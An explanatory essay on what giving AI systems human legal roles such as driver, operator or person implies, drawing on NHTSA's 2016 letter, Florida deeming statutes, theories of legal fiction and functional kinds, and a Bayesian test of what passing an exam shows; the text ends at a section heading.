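# Human legal roles for AI: what calling a system a driver, agent, author or person shows about it

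## What is a human legal role, and how can an AI be given one?

A legal role, such as driver, agent, author or employee, has legal conditions for holding it and legal consequences that follow from holding it. Lawmakers designed most of these roles for humans because only humans could drive a car or write a book. In the past decade or so, legislators, regulators and companies have started to give some of them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The motive is often practical, since a rule about what "the driver" must be able to see or reach is hard to apply to a car that no person drives. But the roles have ordinary names, so people who hear that a machine is a "driver" or an "author" may form beliefs about the machine as well as about the law.

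The driver is the best-known case. In November 2015 Google wrote to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal car safety standards, about a planned car without a steering wheel or pedals. The standards mention "the driver" in many places, and federal regulations define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. Google's car would have no such occupant. NHTSA (2016) replied that it would interpret "driver" as the car's self-driving computer system, reasoning that if no human in the car can drive it, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

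Someone who hears only the headline, that the US government counts a computer as a driver, may conclude that the computer drives safely, that the police can fine it, or that it can be careless in the way a human driver can. She might even wonder whether someone could wrong it, for example by scrapping it without cause. The subheading of IEEE Spectrum's *A Google Car Can Qualify As A Legal Driver* made a similar joke: a robotic car still couldn't vote or order a drink, "Not yet". These conclusions are of different kinds, and different facts bear on each.

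Whether the software drives safely depends on its record on the road. Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents. Waymo is the company that grew out of Google's project. Its software had been doing the driving throughout, in the sense NHTSA meant, regardless of how well it drove.

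Whether the police can fine the software depends on the traffic code. Newsday (2025) reported that officers in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn in September 2025 but wrote no ticket. A sergeant explained that they could ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation. California still does not fine the software, but under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who sees a violation may now issue a notice to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer judged the driving dangerous, and may lose its permit if it does not.

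Carelessness is harder, because the word has two uses. A court may call driving careless when it falls short of the standard courts expect of drivers, and one could measure a machine against that standard. In everyday speech, calling a driver careless is a reproach for not caring enough about other people on the road, which makes sense only if the driver could have cared. A safety standard for brakes and indicator lights has no bearing on whether the computer can be wronged.

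### Conditions and consequences

A ship's captain is a simple example of a legal role. Someone becomes captain by meeting certain conditions, chiefly being appointed to command the vessel, and certain consequences follow, including a duty to look after the passengers and crew. Anyone who meets the conditions gets the consequences, however well they sail. Kurki's *Legal Personhood* (2023) cites a scheme that Claudio Novelli, Giorgio Bongiovanni and Giovanni Sartor devised for legal personality, but it fits roles in general. The scheme covers what triggers a status, what follows from it, and what reasons justify attaching those consequences to that trigger. For the captain, the reason is presumably that a ship in trouble needs one person in charge.

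The encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* repeats a story by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart about a ship's captain. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He was drunk every night of his final voyage, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. "Responsible" refers first to a duty that came with the post, then to having caused a disaster, and then to having a sound mind. Only the duty follows from his being captain. We learn the other two facts from what happened on the voyage and from the doctors.

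It helps to distinguish the legal role from the role word, the ordinary noun that names it and keeps its everyday associations. The philosopher John Dewey argued in 1926 that a "person" in law might be nothing more than a "right-and-duty-bearing unit", and that the word's popular meaning would be as irrelevant as the properties of dry solids are to a dry wine. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, quotes the passage in *People and Persons* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) but warns that even well-trained lawyers confuse the two senses, because in daily life only people are persons. Dewey's comparison somewhat understates this problem, since the word "dry" doesn't mislead wine drinkers, but plenty of people expect a driver to be paying attention.

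### How an AI comes to hold a role

Legislators can give an AI a human legal role by statute. Under the Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation* (2017), the operator of a self-driving car was the person who switched on the self-driving technology. Legislators amended the section in 2019, and under the later text, *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), the automated driving system, when engaged, "shall be deemed to be the operator". A car's legal operator could therefore have changed without any change to its software. Lawyers call this kind of rule, by which one thing counts as another for stated purposes, a deeming provision. Florida's applies for the purposes of a single chapter of the code, "unless the context otherwise requires". Some deeming provisions are legal fictions, which are statements that courts treat as true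 for a purpose although they are false or nobody knows them to be true.

Florida's legislators also gave the system only some of an operator's duties. Under the Florida Statutes' *Exemption* (2023), the state's chapter on driving licences does not apply to a fully autonomous vehicle running without a human operator, so the system deemed to be the operator needs no licence. A Florida Senate bill summary records a further exemption from duties such as giving information and rendering aid after a crash. These exemptions leave fairly little of the operator's role, and someone who knew only the word "operator" would guess wrong about both.

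An agency or a court can also read an existing word to cover a machine, without new legislation. NHTSA did this in 2016, when it treated Google's software as the driver of its car. The agency acknowledged that an interpretation can clarify a regulation but cannot rewrite it, and that naming the software as the driver "does not end the inquiry", because Google would still have to show that its car met each standard. Interpreters must give a reason why the old word fits, so an interpretation can be some evidence about the machine, unlike a statute that simply assigns the role. NHTSA's reason was that the system would actually do the driving, which treats "driver" as a functional kind, a class defined by what its members do rather than what they are made of. This evidence is weak, though, because the agency relied on Google's own description of a vehicle still in development and confined its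 answer to the circumstances Google had set out.

Companies and journalists can use a role word with no legal effect. Google called its system an AI "driver" before any regulator had agreed. After NHTSA replied, some press reports described its answer loosely. Fortune (2016) reported that regulators could count the system as the driver under federal law, though the reply concerned only a set of vehicle safety standards. IEEE Spectrum's headline made the car a legal driver, though NHTSA had given the role to a computer inside it. Orts similarly complains that products with human names, such as "Alexa" or "Claude", encourage people to take a machine for a person. Someone who reads "driver" in a headline cannot tell from the word whether it comes from a statute, an agency's letter or a marketing department.

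### Person, liability, blame and moral status

Companies held human legal roles long before computers did. Because companies are familiar, they are a good test of what legal standing involves.

A legal person is anything that can hold rights or duties in its own name under some legal system. Kurki separates natural persons, who are human beings from birth onwards, from artificial or juristic persons such as companies and states. A company is a legal person because it can, for example, own a factory and owe money on it. Something can hold a human legal role without being a legal person. NHTSA described the system it called a driver as "an item of motor vehicle equipment", and the system had no property or debts.

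Liability means having to pay or answer for a harm in law, and it need not involve fault. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, give the example of people who keep animals or dangerous things. Courts may make them pay for the damage even if they did nothing blameworthy, on the view that whoever benefits from a risky thing should also bear its costs. Companies pay on similar grounds when their products injure someone, even if everyone at the company behaved well.

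Someone is morally responsible for what they did if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, this requires certain powers and capacities, which normal adults may have and very young children generally lack. A toddler can cause a fire without deserving blame, and so can an adult who flips a switch with no reason to think it would set off an explosion. Philosophers dispute whether a company itself, and not just its managers, can deserve blame. Christian List (2021) argues that organised groups can be responsible agents, and that AI systems might be too.

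An entity has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so it can be wronged. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives roughly this definition and uses animals as an example. An animal has moral status if there is some reason to spare it suffering for its own sake, whatever the effect on anyone else. Few people think a company has moral status, and when a court dissolves one, their sympathy is for its workers and creditors. Some philosophers defend moral rights for groups, despite the usual objection that a group feels nothing.

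A company is a legal person and can be held liable. It can arguably be blamed, but it probably can't be wronged. Kurki calls infants, by contrast, passive legal persons, because others have to administer their rights and nobody holds them responsible for what they do. Yet on the ordinary view, an infant matters morally as much as any adult.

Bertolini and Episcopo apply the separation of legal personhood from moral status to AI. Legislators could make software that trades on capital markets a legal person, in order to register it and set limits on what it may do, without changing its moral status. They also deny that machines can be morally responsible, because humans set the machines' goals and the machines do not grasp the moral significance of their actions. This denial rests on a judgment about the technology of 2022, and newer systems might prove it wrong. The point about legal personhood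 is safer because it does not depend on how capable the software is.

### Three groups of conclusions and two errors

People draw three kinds of conclusions from role words. Some, such as "it drives safely", are about capacities, meaning what the system can do and how well. Others are about responsibility, which includes both liability ("the police can fine it") and blame ("it was careless"). The rest, such as "someone could wrong it", are about moral status. These groups overlap a little, because a system needs some capacities before anyone can fairly blame it and, on many views, before it can matter morally. They are worth separating because they need different evidence. Tests and records show capacities, and the wording of a rule shows who is liable. A rule doesn't establish blame or moral status, which both require an argument about what the system is like.

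One mistake is to read human traits into whatever holds the role, for example by taking "driver" to mean a careful driver. People can make the same mistake about moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status cautions against inferring it simply from the existence of rights, and adds that there can be good reasons to treat a being *as if* it had a certain status when it does not. Kant, on one reading, thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it might lead people to mistreat one another. A deeming provision treats a machine in a similar as-if way, usually for reasons that concern the people around it.

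The opposite error is to deny someone's real traits because lawmakers refused them a legal role, and history has terrible examples of it. Legal systems that allowed slavery denied enslaved people full legal personhood, and the common-law doctrine of coverture merged much of a married woman's legal identity into her husband's. Neither rule was evidence of what the people under it could do, think or suffer. The law of slavery was also inconsistent. In the United States before the Civil War, as Kurki notes, prosecutors could charge enslaved people with crimes and the accused could appeal their convictions, so courts treated them as capable of guilt while the law otherwise counted them as property.

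The error has so far been less serious with machines. The San Bruno police joked "No driver, no hands, no clue" about a taxi they had stopped after an illegal turn, but a missing box on a form is not evidence that nothing was driving the car. The error could be more serious if AI systems ever became conscious. List suggests, as a very hypothetical possibility, that there might then be a case for giving them a stronger moral status. A statute declaring that no AI system is a person would not settle whether any were conscious, just as the law of slavery did not settle what enslaved people could feel.

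## When does a legal fiction mislead?

Critics have complained for centuries that legal fictions deceive people. The best-known modern answer comes from Lon Fuller, an American law professor who published three articles on legal fictions in 1930 and 1931. According to *Jerome Frank, Lon Fuller, and a Romantic Pragmatism* (Barzun, 2018), Fuller defined a fiction as either "a statement propounded with a complete or partial consciousness of its falsity" or "a false statement recognized as having utility". Someone who uses such a fiction knows that the statement is untrue and isn't trying to fool anyone, so it is neither a mistake nor a lie.

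In one of Fuller's examples, a child is injured on someone's land. A judge may feel sure that the landowner should pay without being able to say why, and so may write that the owner must be "deemed to have invited" the child, though nobody did. Fuller thought that judges often resort to such fictions because they do not know how else to state a new principle, and he saw little harm in this as long as they remembered that they were using a fiction. He wrote, "A fiction taken seriously, i.e., 'believed', becomes dangerous and loses its utility."

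A judge who came to believe that the owner had really invited the child might start asking whether the child had accepted, or whether the owner had withdrawn the invitation by putting up a sign. The answers would then decide cases, although the original reason for making owners pay was presumably to keep children safe. Soifer (1992) reports in *Constitutional Fictions* that Fuller compared fictions to scaffolding, which builders take down once they no longer need it.

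Fuller's safeguard is that the people who use a fiction know it is false, and he was thinking mainly of judges. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and fierce critic of fictions, worried more about the other people who hear legal language. *Bentham's Theory of Fictions* (Stolzenberg, 1999) collects some of his attacks, including the charge that lawyers mystified the public by "wrapping up the real dispositions of the law in a covering of nonsense". Bentham agreed that lawyers knew their fictions were false, and this was part of his complaint.

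### Minorca in London

When Britain occupied the Mediterranean island of Minorca, its governor there, John Mostyn, imprisoned a resident named Anthony Fabrigas. Futility Closet's *A Legal Fiction* (2021) explains that nobody could sue the governor on the island without his approval, so Fabrigas sued him in London, in the Court of Common Pleas.

According to *Legal Fictions*, an 1888 article in The Spectator, a plaintiff had to state exactly where the injury had taken place. If Fabrigas had written simply that Mostyn assaulted him in Minorca, the court would have had to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. His lawyers therefore wrote that the assault took place "at Minorca (to wit) at London", in the parish of St Mary-le-Bow and the ward of Cheap. The court accepted this and did not let Mostyn reply that Minorca was not in London. Klerman notes in *Legal Fictions as Strategic Instruments*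 that plaintiffs in nearly every case in English courts alleged false facts, such as leases and promises that had never existed, and that judges stopped defendants from contesting them.

Fabrigas won £3,000 and costs. Mostyn appealed, and in 1774 Lord Mansfield, the chief justice of the King's Bench, upheld the court's right to hear the case. He asked whether any judge had ever thought that a plaintiff who pleaded this way really meant that a distant fort was in Cheapside, and answered that the claim was a fiction of form. His rule for such fictions was that nobody may contradict one to defeat the purpose it was invented for, "but you may contradict it for every other purpose".

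The fiction that Minorca was in the London ward of Cheap settled only whether a London court could try the case. Mostyn could still dispute what he had done to Fabrigas. Mansfield also held that the content of foreign law was a question of fact, to be proved by evidence, so the court still treated Minorca's law as foreign. A churchwarden could not have used the fiction to collect parish rates from the Minorcans, because for that purpose anyone could have disputed where the island was.

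Nobody was deceived, partly because Mansfield had said what the fiction was for and partly because it was so absurd. Some earlier judges had been less open. When a bond was dated at Antwerp, they would take "Antwerp" to be the name of a London tavern. This seems to me more misleading than Mansfield's fiction, since a later reader of the record could well believe that the tavern existed.

Calling a computer "the driver" of a car in law is more like the tavern example than the island one, because a listener could easily take the label literally.

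### Useful falsehoods, and rules that describe nothing

Fuller borrowed much of his outlook from the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger, whose book *The Philosophy of 'As If'* treats fictions as a normal part of thinking. Campbell (1960) quotes Vaihinger's definition of fictions as hypotheses "known to be false" that people use "because of their utility". For example, a physics student who treats a slope as frictionless gets a roughly correct answer with much less work, without believing that real slopes are frictionless. On this view, a falsehood does no harm as long as people use it only for the purposes it suits.

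Fuller went further. According to Barzun, Fuller thought Vaihinger had shown that even calling fictions false was misleading, because all our concepts are tools for dealing with the world, not copies of it. This is hard to apply to Fabrigas's pleading, since Minorca is not in London on any theory of concepts. If every concept is a fiction, the word also no longer distinguishes his pleading from an ordinary address. The more modest claim about useful falsehoods is enough here.

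The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen objected in 1919 that many supposed legal fictions contain no falsehood. *What's in a Name?* (Luft 2024) explains this with a rule of German inheritance law. If a man dies while his child is in the womb, the child can inherit, because the civil code deems a child already conceived to have been born before the death. The legislators were telling courts to treat the child as they would treat one already born. An instruction can't be false, so the rule isn't one of Vaihinger's useful falsehoods, even though the child had not been born. More generally, Kelsen argued that legislators create legal classifications, so they can't get them wrong in the way that a witness can get a date wrong.

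One can check this by rewriting the rule without the fiction. "Children conceived before the death can inherit too" has the same effect in court and contains nothing untrue. The Minorca pleading is slightly harder to rewrite because it was a litigant's statement of fact rather than a legislator's instruction, but "London courts may hear claims against colonial governors" would have had the same effect.

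Kelsen's objection is right about the rule but does not address how readers understand it. English common law called a child born outside marriage *filius nullius*, nobody's son. As Dewey (1926) points out in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*, lawyers did not mean that the child had no biological father, only that he lacked the rights of a son born in wedlock. The boy's neighbours may not have made that distinction, and the phrase was cruel whatever the lawyers meant by it.

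Florida's legislators likewise made no claim about driving skill when they made an automated system the legal operator of a car. A passenger may still form a false belief if he takes "operator" to mean someone alert and competent. Petroski (2013), in *Legal fictions and the limits of legal language*, argues that one of Fuller's main concerns was the points at which legal language stops communicating. This is a good example, because the legislators used the word properly and the passenger misunderstood it by giving it the meaning it has outside the law.

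### Which disagreements are real

Drawing on analytic philosophy, Luft thinks that much of the argument about fictions is merely verbal. He separates seven questions that writers tend to run together, including whether a fictitious thing exists, whether a sentence about it can be true, what people can learn from it, and whether it is worth having. He argues that critics who call fictions falsehoods mostly confuse existence with truth. The Gulbenkian Foundation is not a human being, but the sentence "according to a fiction, the Gulbenkian Foundation is a person" is true. When lawyers say that the foundation is a person, they are leaving out "according to a fiction", much as someone might say "That's a pipe" about Magritte's painting of a pipe.

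If Luft is right, Fuller and Kelsen have little to disagree about in the inheritance case. Both would accept that the child was unborn when the father died and that the child inherits, even if Fuller calls the short sentence false and Kelsen calls the full one an instruction.

Scholars disagree about whether legal fictions deceive. Luft argues that anyone who has understood the missing words will not be deceived. That is true, but some audiences will not understand them. A visitor to the gallery can see the canvas and the frame, while readers of a newspaper headline have no such clue. Only evidence about those readers could show how many of them supply the missing words. Luft also grants that fictions sometimes help to hide a change in the law, but he regards this as an occasional use and not part of their nature.

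The other real disagreement is about whether a fiction's result is worth having. Monks and nuns in the Middle Ages died a "monastic death" in law when they took their vows, so they could no longer own property or make contracts. Treating the monastery as a person solved a practical problem by letting it own land. Luft contrasts this with the fiction of *terra nullius*, under which Britain treated New South Wales as land belonging to no one when it began to settle Australia. People were living there, and the fiction served to block their claims. There is a good reason to let a monastery hold land even without the fiction that it is a person, whereas nothing justifies taking the land in New South Wales in that way without the fiction of *terra nullius*.

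A fiction can therefore be unjust without misleading anyone. The rules would have been just as bad if everyone involved had known that Australia was inhabited, or who a child's father was.

### The company as a person

The most successful legal fiction is probably corporate personhood. The English legal historian F. W. Maitland, from whom Dewey took the phrase, called a corporation a "right-and-duty-bearing unit". Maitland observed that many legal statements about x and y, such as "if x owes y money, y can sue", hold whether each is a man or a corporation. Others don't apply to corporations, which "can neither marry nor be given in marriage". Schane's *The Corporation Is a Person* gives more examples from American law. Corporations can make contracts, buy land, commit torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) and sue, but they cannot vote, hold public office or be jailed.

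Dewey wanted lawyers to use "person" only in this sense. He was arguing against jurists who thought the law could count something as a person only if it had certain inner properties, usually including a will, and who tried to settle legal questions by asking whether groups had those properties. Dewey replied that nobody agreed on what a will was and that courts had managed well enough without knowing.

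He also showed that the same theory could serve opposite ends. In the thirteenth century Pope Innocent IV taught that a church body was a fictitious person, without a body or a will, so it could not be excommunicated as a unit. This ensured that the punishment fell on each of its members. Centuries later, the idea that a corporation had no soul and so could do no wrong helped companies avoid liability. Some people ascribed a real personality to trade unions to make them pay damages, and others denied it to keep the unions' property out of reach. When a theory of what persons are can support either result, something else is probably deciding the case.

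Dewey preferred to define a legal subject by consequences. It makes sense to assign rights and duties to things that act differently depending on which rights and duties they have. Trees and molecules behave the same whatever the law says about them. This makes the choice of legal persons partly a matter of fact, but the relevant facts are about what happens when the law assigns rights, not about a thing's intrinsic nature. Dewey's definition leaves open whether legal personhood has any bearing on moral status.

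Courts did not always follow this advice. According to Dewey, American judges reasoned that corporations, though artificial and fictitious, had all the natural rights of an individual, "since after all they were legal persons". The argument is that the law counts companies as persons so that they can own property and sue, that persons have natural rights, and that companies therefore have them too. The conclusion does not follow, because the first step uses "person" in Maitland's sense and the second uses it to mean human beings. Dewey's version is a hostile summary, not a quotation from a judgment. But Soifer also says that the idea of the company as a constitutional person "spread like kudzu", a fast-growing vine, after the Supreme Court put it forward in 1886 in remarks that were not needed to decide the case.

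The conclusion could still be partly right. Shareholders are human beings, and a state that seized a company's property without a hearing would harm them. This is a decent reason to give companies some constitutional protection. But it supports protecting property, and extending it to freedom of religion would take much more argument, whereas "companies are persons" seems to justify every right at once.

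The British Parliament had a better reason for extending the word "person". Under the Interpretation Act of 1889, the word in later statutes included "any body of persons corporate or unincorporate", "unless the contrary intention appears". Dewey cites Maitland's explanation that the drafters probably wanted to bring in local authorities, such as boards of health, that were not corporations. One can give this reason without using the word "person". For example, a rule against dumping waste in a river should bind a board of health as much as a butcher. The exception allows for statutes, such as those on marriage, where including a board of health would make no sense.

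People can also wrongly treat a legal status as having no effect because it is called a fiction. Aron Salomon, a London boot manufacturer, turned his business into a company in which he held almost all the shares and his family held the rest. When it failed, the Court of Appeal held him responsible for its debts, and its judges described the company as a myth and a fiction. The House of Lords reversed the decision in *Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd* (1896), looking instead at what the statute required. The statute made anyone with a single share a shareholder, and one judge asked where it required shareholders to be independent of one another. Someone who argued that nobody has to answer for an operator's duties because a self-driving system is only a fictional operator would be making the Court of Appeal's mistake.

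### Signs of a misleading fiction

Mansfield's fiction had a stated limit, and a fiction often starts to mislead when people drop the limit. "Person for the purpose of owning property" becomes "person", and "operator for the purposes of this chapter" becomes "operator". This shorthand is usually harmless, as when we say that a company owns a factory without confusing ourselves about companies. The omission matters when somebody draws a conclusion that the longer phrase would not have supported.

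A second sign is that an argument depends on the ordinary meaning of the role word. We can check this by replacing the word with a more neutral term. "Companies are right-and-duty-bearing units, so they have the natural rights of a human being" is unpersuasive, and so is "Florida assigns this system some of an operator's duties, so something is watching the road". Other arguments still work after the replacement. NHTSA called Google's software the driver because it would actually do the driving, and from that fact we can conclude, without using the word "driver", that the software would steer the car.

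The remaining sign that a legal fiction is misleading is that nobody can give a reason for extending the role apart from the label itself. Suppose a company lists a software agent as an employee, and someone argues that the company therefore owes it a month's notice before switching it off. Human employees get notice largely because they need time to find another income. The software doesn't need an income, so that reason doesn't apply, and anyone who wanted notice for it would need a reason other than its being listed as an employee.

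## What does filling a role show about the thing that fills it?

A machine sometimes gets a legal role because it does the work. NHTSA, for example, called Google's software the driver because it did the driving. Whether it is reasonable to also credit the software with other things drivers have, such as attention or concern for pedestrians, depends on what the members of a class like "driver" have in common.

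### Gold and clocks

Gold is a natural kind, a class whose members share an inner structure. Every gold atom has 79 protons, which is why all pure gold has the same density and melting point. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one sample doesn't need to test the next.

A sundial, a pendulum clock and a wristwatch are all clocks because they tell the time, though they have hardly any parts in common. Someone who opens a pendulum clock and finds a weight on a chain learns nothing about the inside of the watch. Philosophers call functional kinds like clocks multiply realisable, meaning that different things can carry out the same function. *Legal Realism and Functional Kinds* (Spaak, 2021) repeats an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Payments take very different physical forms, such as coins and bank transfers, so economists may find laws about payments, but it would be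 an extraordinary accident if any law of physics covered exactly those events.

Something is a driver because of what it does, as with a clock, rather than because of what it is made of, as with gold. But until recently every driver was also a human being, so people may expect drivers to have human traits that driving doesn't require. Similarly, if every clock had been a pendulum clock, people might expect a sundial to tick and need winding.

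### Functional kinds in legal theory

According to Spaak, the legal philosopher Michael Moore holds that "lawyer", "knife" and "vehicle" name functional kinds, and so do legal terms such as "malice". To find a thing's function, Moore would list its effects, identify the larger system it belongs to and that system's goal, and pick the effect that contributes most to the goal. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping does much for the body's health. Moore applies the method to law itself and concludes that law's function is to coordinate people's behaviour, which serves the common good.

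One objection to defining law by its function is that other things serve the same function. The legal scholar Brian Tamanaha points out that customs, habits and moral norms also keep order, though nobody calls them law, just as a rock can drive a nail without being a hammer. Mihal (2017), in *Defending a Functional Kinds Account of Law*, answers that having a function is different from serving one. A kettle can hold a door open, but it isn't a doorstop, because holding doors is not what kettles are for. A thing has a function if its maker designed it for that purpose, or if things of its kind continue to exist because they had that effect. A hammer too rusty to drive nails is therefore still a hammer, though a bad one. A rock that can't drive a nail isn't faulty, because driving nails was never its function.

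This is a good answer to Tamanaha, but it makes belonging to a functional kind poor evidence of ability. In Mihal's sense, a self-driving system would be a driver from the day its engineers designed it to drive, even if it crashed the same day. Serving a function is better evidence, since a kettle holding a door open must be heavy enough to do so.

Nobody designed people to drive, so a person like Sally is a driver because she drives. Mihal notices that "the law is functioning" makes sense by itself, while "Sally is functioning" sounds strange. A reader who hears that some software is a driver may suppose that it has driven as Sally has, when the speaker knows only that its makers built it to drive.

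Some AI systems were never made for a single purpose. In *Law as an Artefact*, Roversi (2019) surveys theories of artefacts and finds that neither the maker's intention, nor function, nor history is enough alone to explain what kind of thing an artefact is. People use objects in ways their makers never intended, and they make some objects with no clear function. A general-purpose chatbot on a shop's complaints desk is more like a kettle used as a doorstop than an object made to be one, and its title there shows only that the shop is using it in that role.

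Spaak thinks that functional kinds should not have a central place in legal theory. One reason is that Moore's method does not settle what a thing's function is, because the answer depends on how broadly one describes its effects and which goal one assumes. Different writers have taken the goal of law to be order, individual liberty or justice, while Hart thought it futile to look for any purpose beyond guiding conduct. Human roles have the same problem. A lifeguard might be there to pull people out of the water, to prevent drownings by any means, or to keep order on the beach, and a machine could do one of these well and the others not at all.

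Spaak also argues that a thing's function does not explain its behaviour. A chair holds up the person sitting in it because its materials hold together, and the fact that it is a chair adds nothing to that explanation. If this is right, predicting what a role-holder will do in a new situation requires knowing how it works, not just which role it has.

This goes a little too far. People reasonably sit on unfamiliar chairs without inspecting the joints, because chairs that collapse don't sell well. A thing's functional kind is decent evidence that it will perform its function in ordinary conditions, but much weaker evidence about anything else, such as whether a chair would bear three people or survive a winter outdoors. Spaak himself allows that functional kinds help people sort the world into useful categories.

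Moore, Mihal and Spaak argue mostly about law itself and legal concepts, and none of them discusses AI. Their ideas have to be extended to cover machines in human roles, though Moore's use of "lawyer" as an example suggests that the extension is fairly natural.

### Tû-tû

Some legal words seem to describe nothing. The Danish jurist Alf Ross illustrated this in "Tû-Tû", an article published in Danish in 1951 and in English in 1957, with an invented tribe called the Noît-cif ("fiction" backwards). Its members say that anyone who meets his mother-in-law, kills a totem animal or eats the chief's food becomes tû-tû, and that anyone who is tû-tû must go through a purification ceremony. Brożek's *On tû-tû* goes through the argument step by step.

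Ross called "tû-tû" "a word devoid of any meaning whatever", but he thought it useful. Suppose that people who are tû-tû are also unfit for hunting and for combat. With the word, the tribe needs six rules, three for the acts that make someone tû-tû and three for the consequences, instead of nine rules that each link one act to one consequence. Ross thought "ownership" worked the same way. If there were ten ways of coming to own something and ten things that owners may do, the word would replace a hundred rules with twenty.

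He argues that the word refers to nothing by testing its possible meanings. If "tû-tû" means "has done one of the three forbidden things", the rule that eating the chief's food makes someone tû-tû is empty. If it means "must be purified", the rule that people who are tû-tû must be purified is empty. If it means the first in one rule and the second in the other, nobody can reason from the meal to the ceremony, because the word's meaning has changed. Logicians call this equivocation, and someone who argues that software is a driver because it steers, and attentive because it is a driver, makes the same mistake.

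Brożek objects that Ross's argument would also make ordinary words empty. If mangoes count as food and the tribe must share all food, the same steps would show that "food" refers to nothing. This seems right, and it means that Ross's argument can't show that words like "owner" are empty. The objection doesn't undermine the more modest idea that a legal term connects the facts that trigger it to the consequences that follow. Ross himself moved toward this view. *A Very Scandinavian Saga (Part IV)* (Bueno Assalin, 2026) describes how he came to defend legal concepts as tools for presenting rules, against colleagues who dismissed them as mystical.

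Florida law deems an engaged self-driving system to be the vehicle's operator. The rule would work just as well in court if it replaced "operator" with a made-up word like "tû-tû" and listed the legal consequences, but no passenger would take "tû-tû" to mean that the car was watching the road.

These connections also hold only within a particular legal system. Sartor (2008), in *Legal Concepts*, distinguishes understanding a legal concept from applying it. Applying it requires believing that its inferences hold in that legal system. A lawyer from another state can understand what follows from being an operator in Florida without thinking that any of it follows in their own state.

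Links like these also need reasons behind them. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor (2021) argue this about legal personality in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*. An example from Brożek shows why. Someone in the tribe kills an animal that is not a totem but is the chief's only source of meat. The elders have no rule for this, yet they can work out that the killer should probably be purified, because the act resembles both killing a totem and eating the chief's food. The word "tû-tû" helps them find these similar cases, but the resemblance is what justifies the decision.

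"Driver" differs somewhat from "tû-tû" because people used the word "driver" before there were traffic laws, and because the legal conditions for the role often concern real abilities. So we need Ross's account to understand a role's legal consequences, and the account of functional kinds to understand what the role shows about its holder.

### The inference test

The test below combines these two accounts, though none of the writers above proposes it. It consists of three questions to ask when someone draws a conclusion about a thing from its legal role.

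1. Is the conclusion a consequence that the rule attaches to the role?
2. Is it a capacity that the rule required, or that its tests measured?
3. Is it only something that human role-holders share?

When an AI system fills a legal role, we can infer that the role's legal consequences apply and that the system has the capacities it was tested for and shown to have. We can't infer that it has other traits just because humans in that role have them, although other evidence might support that conclusion.

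Suppose a town has a by-law on lifeguards. Candidates must pass a test in which they swim a set distance and tow a dummy to shore, and bathers must obey a lifeguard's signals. A visitor might conclude that she has to leave the water when the lifeguard waves, that he could tow her to shore, and that he would be upset if she drowned. All of this is probably true. The by-law gives her the duty to obey, and the test is evidence that he could tow her. But the by-law doesn't cover the lifeguard's feelings, and she expects him to be upset because he is human.

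If the council amends the by-law so that a rescue drone counts as a lifeguard, she still has to obey its signals. Whether she can expect it to be able to tow her depends on whether the council made it take the exam or exempted it. She no longer has any reason to think the lifeguard would be upset.

A rule can also require an ability that nobody checks, and then filling the role shows only that the applicant claimed to have it. Tests also measure less than people tend to assume. The lifeguard exam probably takes place in calm water, and the examiners do not test whether a candidate would notice a child who has gone quiet or know whom to help first. They can leave these things out because they know that an adult who can tow a dummy to shore can usually do them at least passably. They don't know this about the drone, so the same certificate is weaker evidence that it can do them.

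### The test in numbers

Passing an exam is evidence for a trait only if things with the trait are likelier to pass than things without it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate with the trait ÷ pass rate without it)

Suppose 1,000 driving systems apply for a licence and 50 of them care about pedestrians, whatever that would involve in a machine. If caring doesn't affect exam results and 80% of each group pass, 40 caring systems and 760 others get a licence. Caring systems are then 5% of those licensed, the same share as among the applicants. The table adds four more cases, all with invented figures.

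| Applicants and trait | Have the trait, of 1,000 | Have it and pass | Lack it and pass | Share of passers with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, caring; no effect on the exam | 50 | 40 (80%) | 760 (80%) | 5% |
| Software, caring; helps in the exam | 50 | 40 (80%) | 380 (40%) | 9.5% |
| Software, lane-keeping | 500 | 475 (95%) | 25 (5%) | 95% |
| Software, lane-keeping; trained on the exam route | 500 | 475 (95%) | 250 (50%) | 66% |
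| Humans, caring; no effect on the exam | 990 | 792 (80%) | 8 (80%) | 99% |

If systems that care are twice as likely to pass the driving exam as systems that don't, a licence is evidence of caring, but most licensed systems still don't care if very few did to begin with. A licence is better evidence of lane-keeping, mainly because the exam is designed to detect it. A system that passes is very probably good at lane-keeping, unless developers have trained systems on the exam route and many pass without being able to keep their lane elsewhere.

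The last row shows why the mistake is natural. Nearly all licensed humans care about pedestrians, and anyone who knows drivers will have noticed this. But nearly all the human applicants cared too, so licensing did not raise the share who care. Someone who says "it's a licensed driver, so it must care" is applying the 99% from the last row to the software in the first.

When a deeming provision gives a role to every system of some type, whether or not those systems have the trait in question, holding the role is no evidence that a system has the trait or lacks it. Being excluded by a rule that bars all machines is no evidence either.

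Engineers can find the pass rates for lane-keeping by watching the systems on the road. Nobody can do this for caring, because nobody knows how to tell which systems care. The rates for caring are therefore guesses, and two people who start with very different guesses will probably still disagree after the exam. They can at least ask whether caring would have helped a system pass.

### When doing the job might be having the capacity

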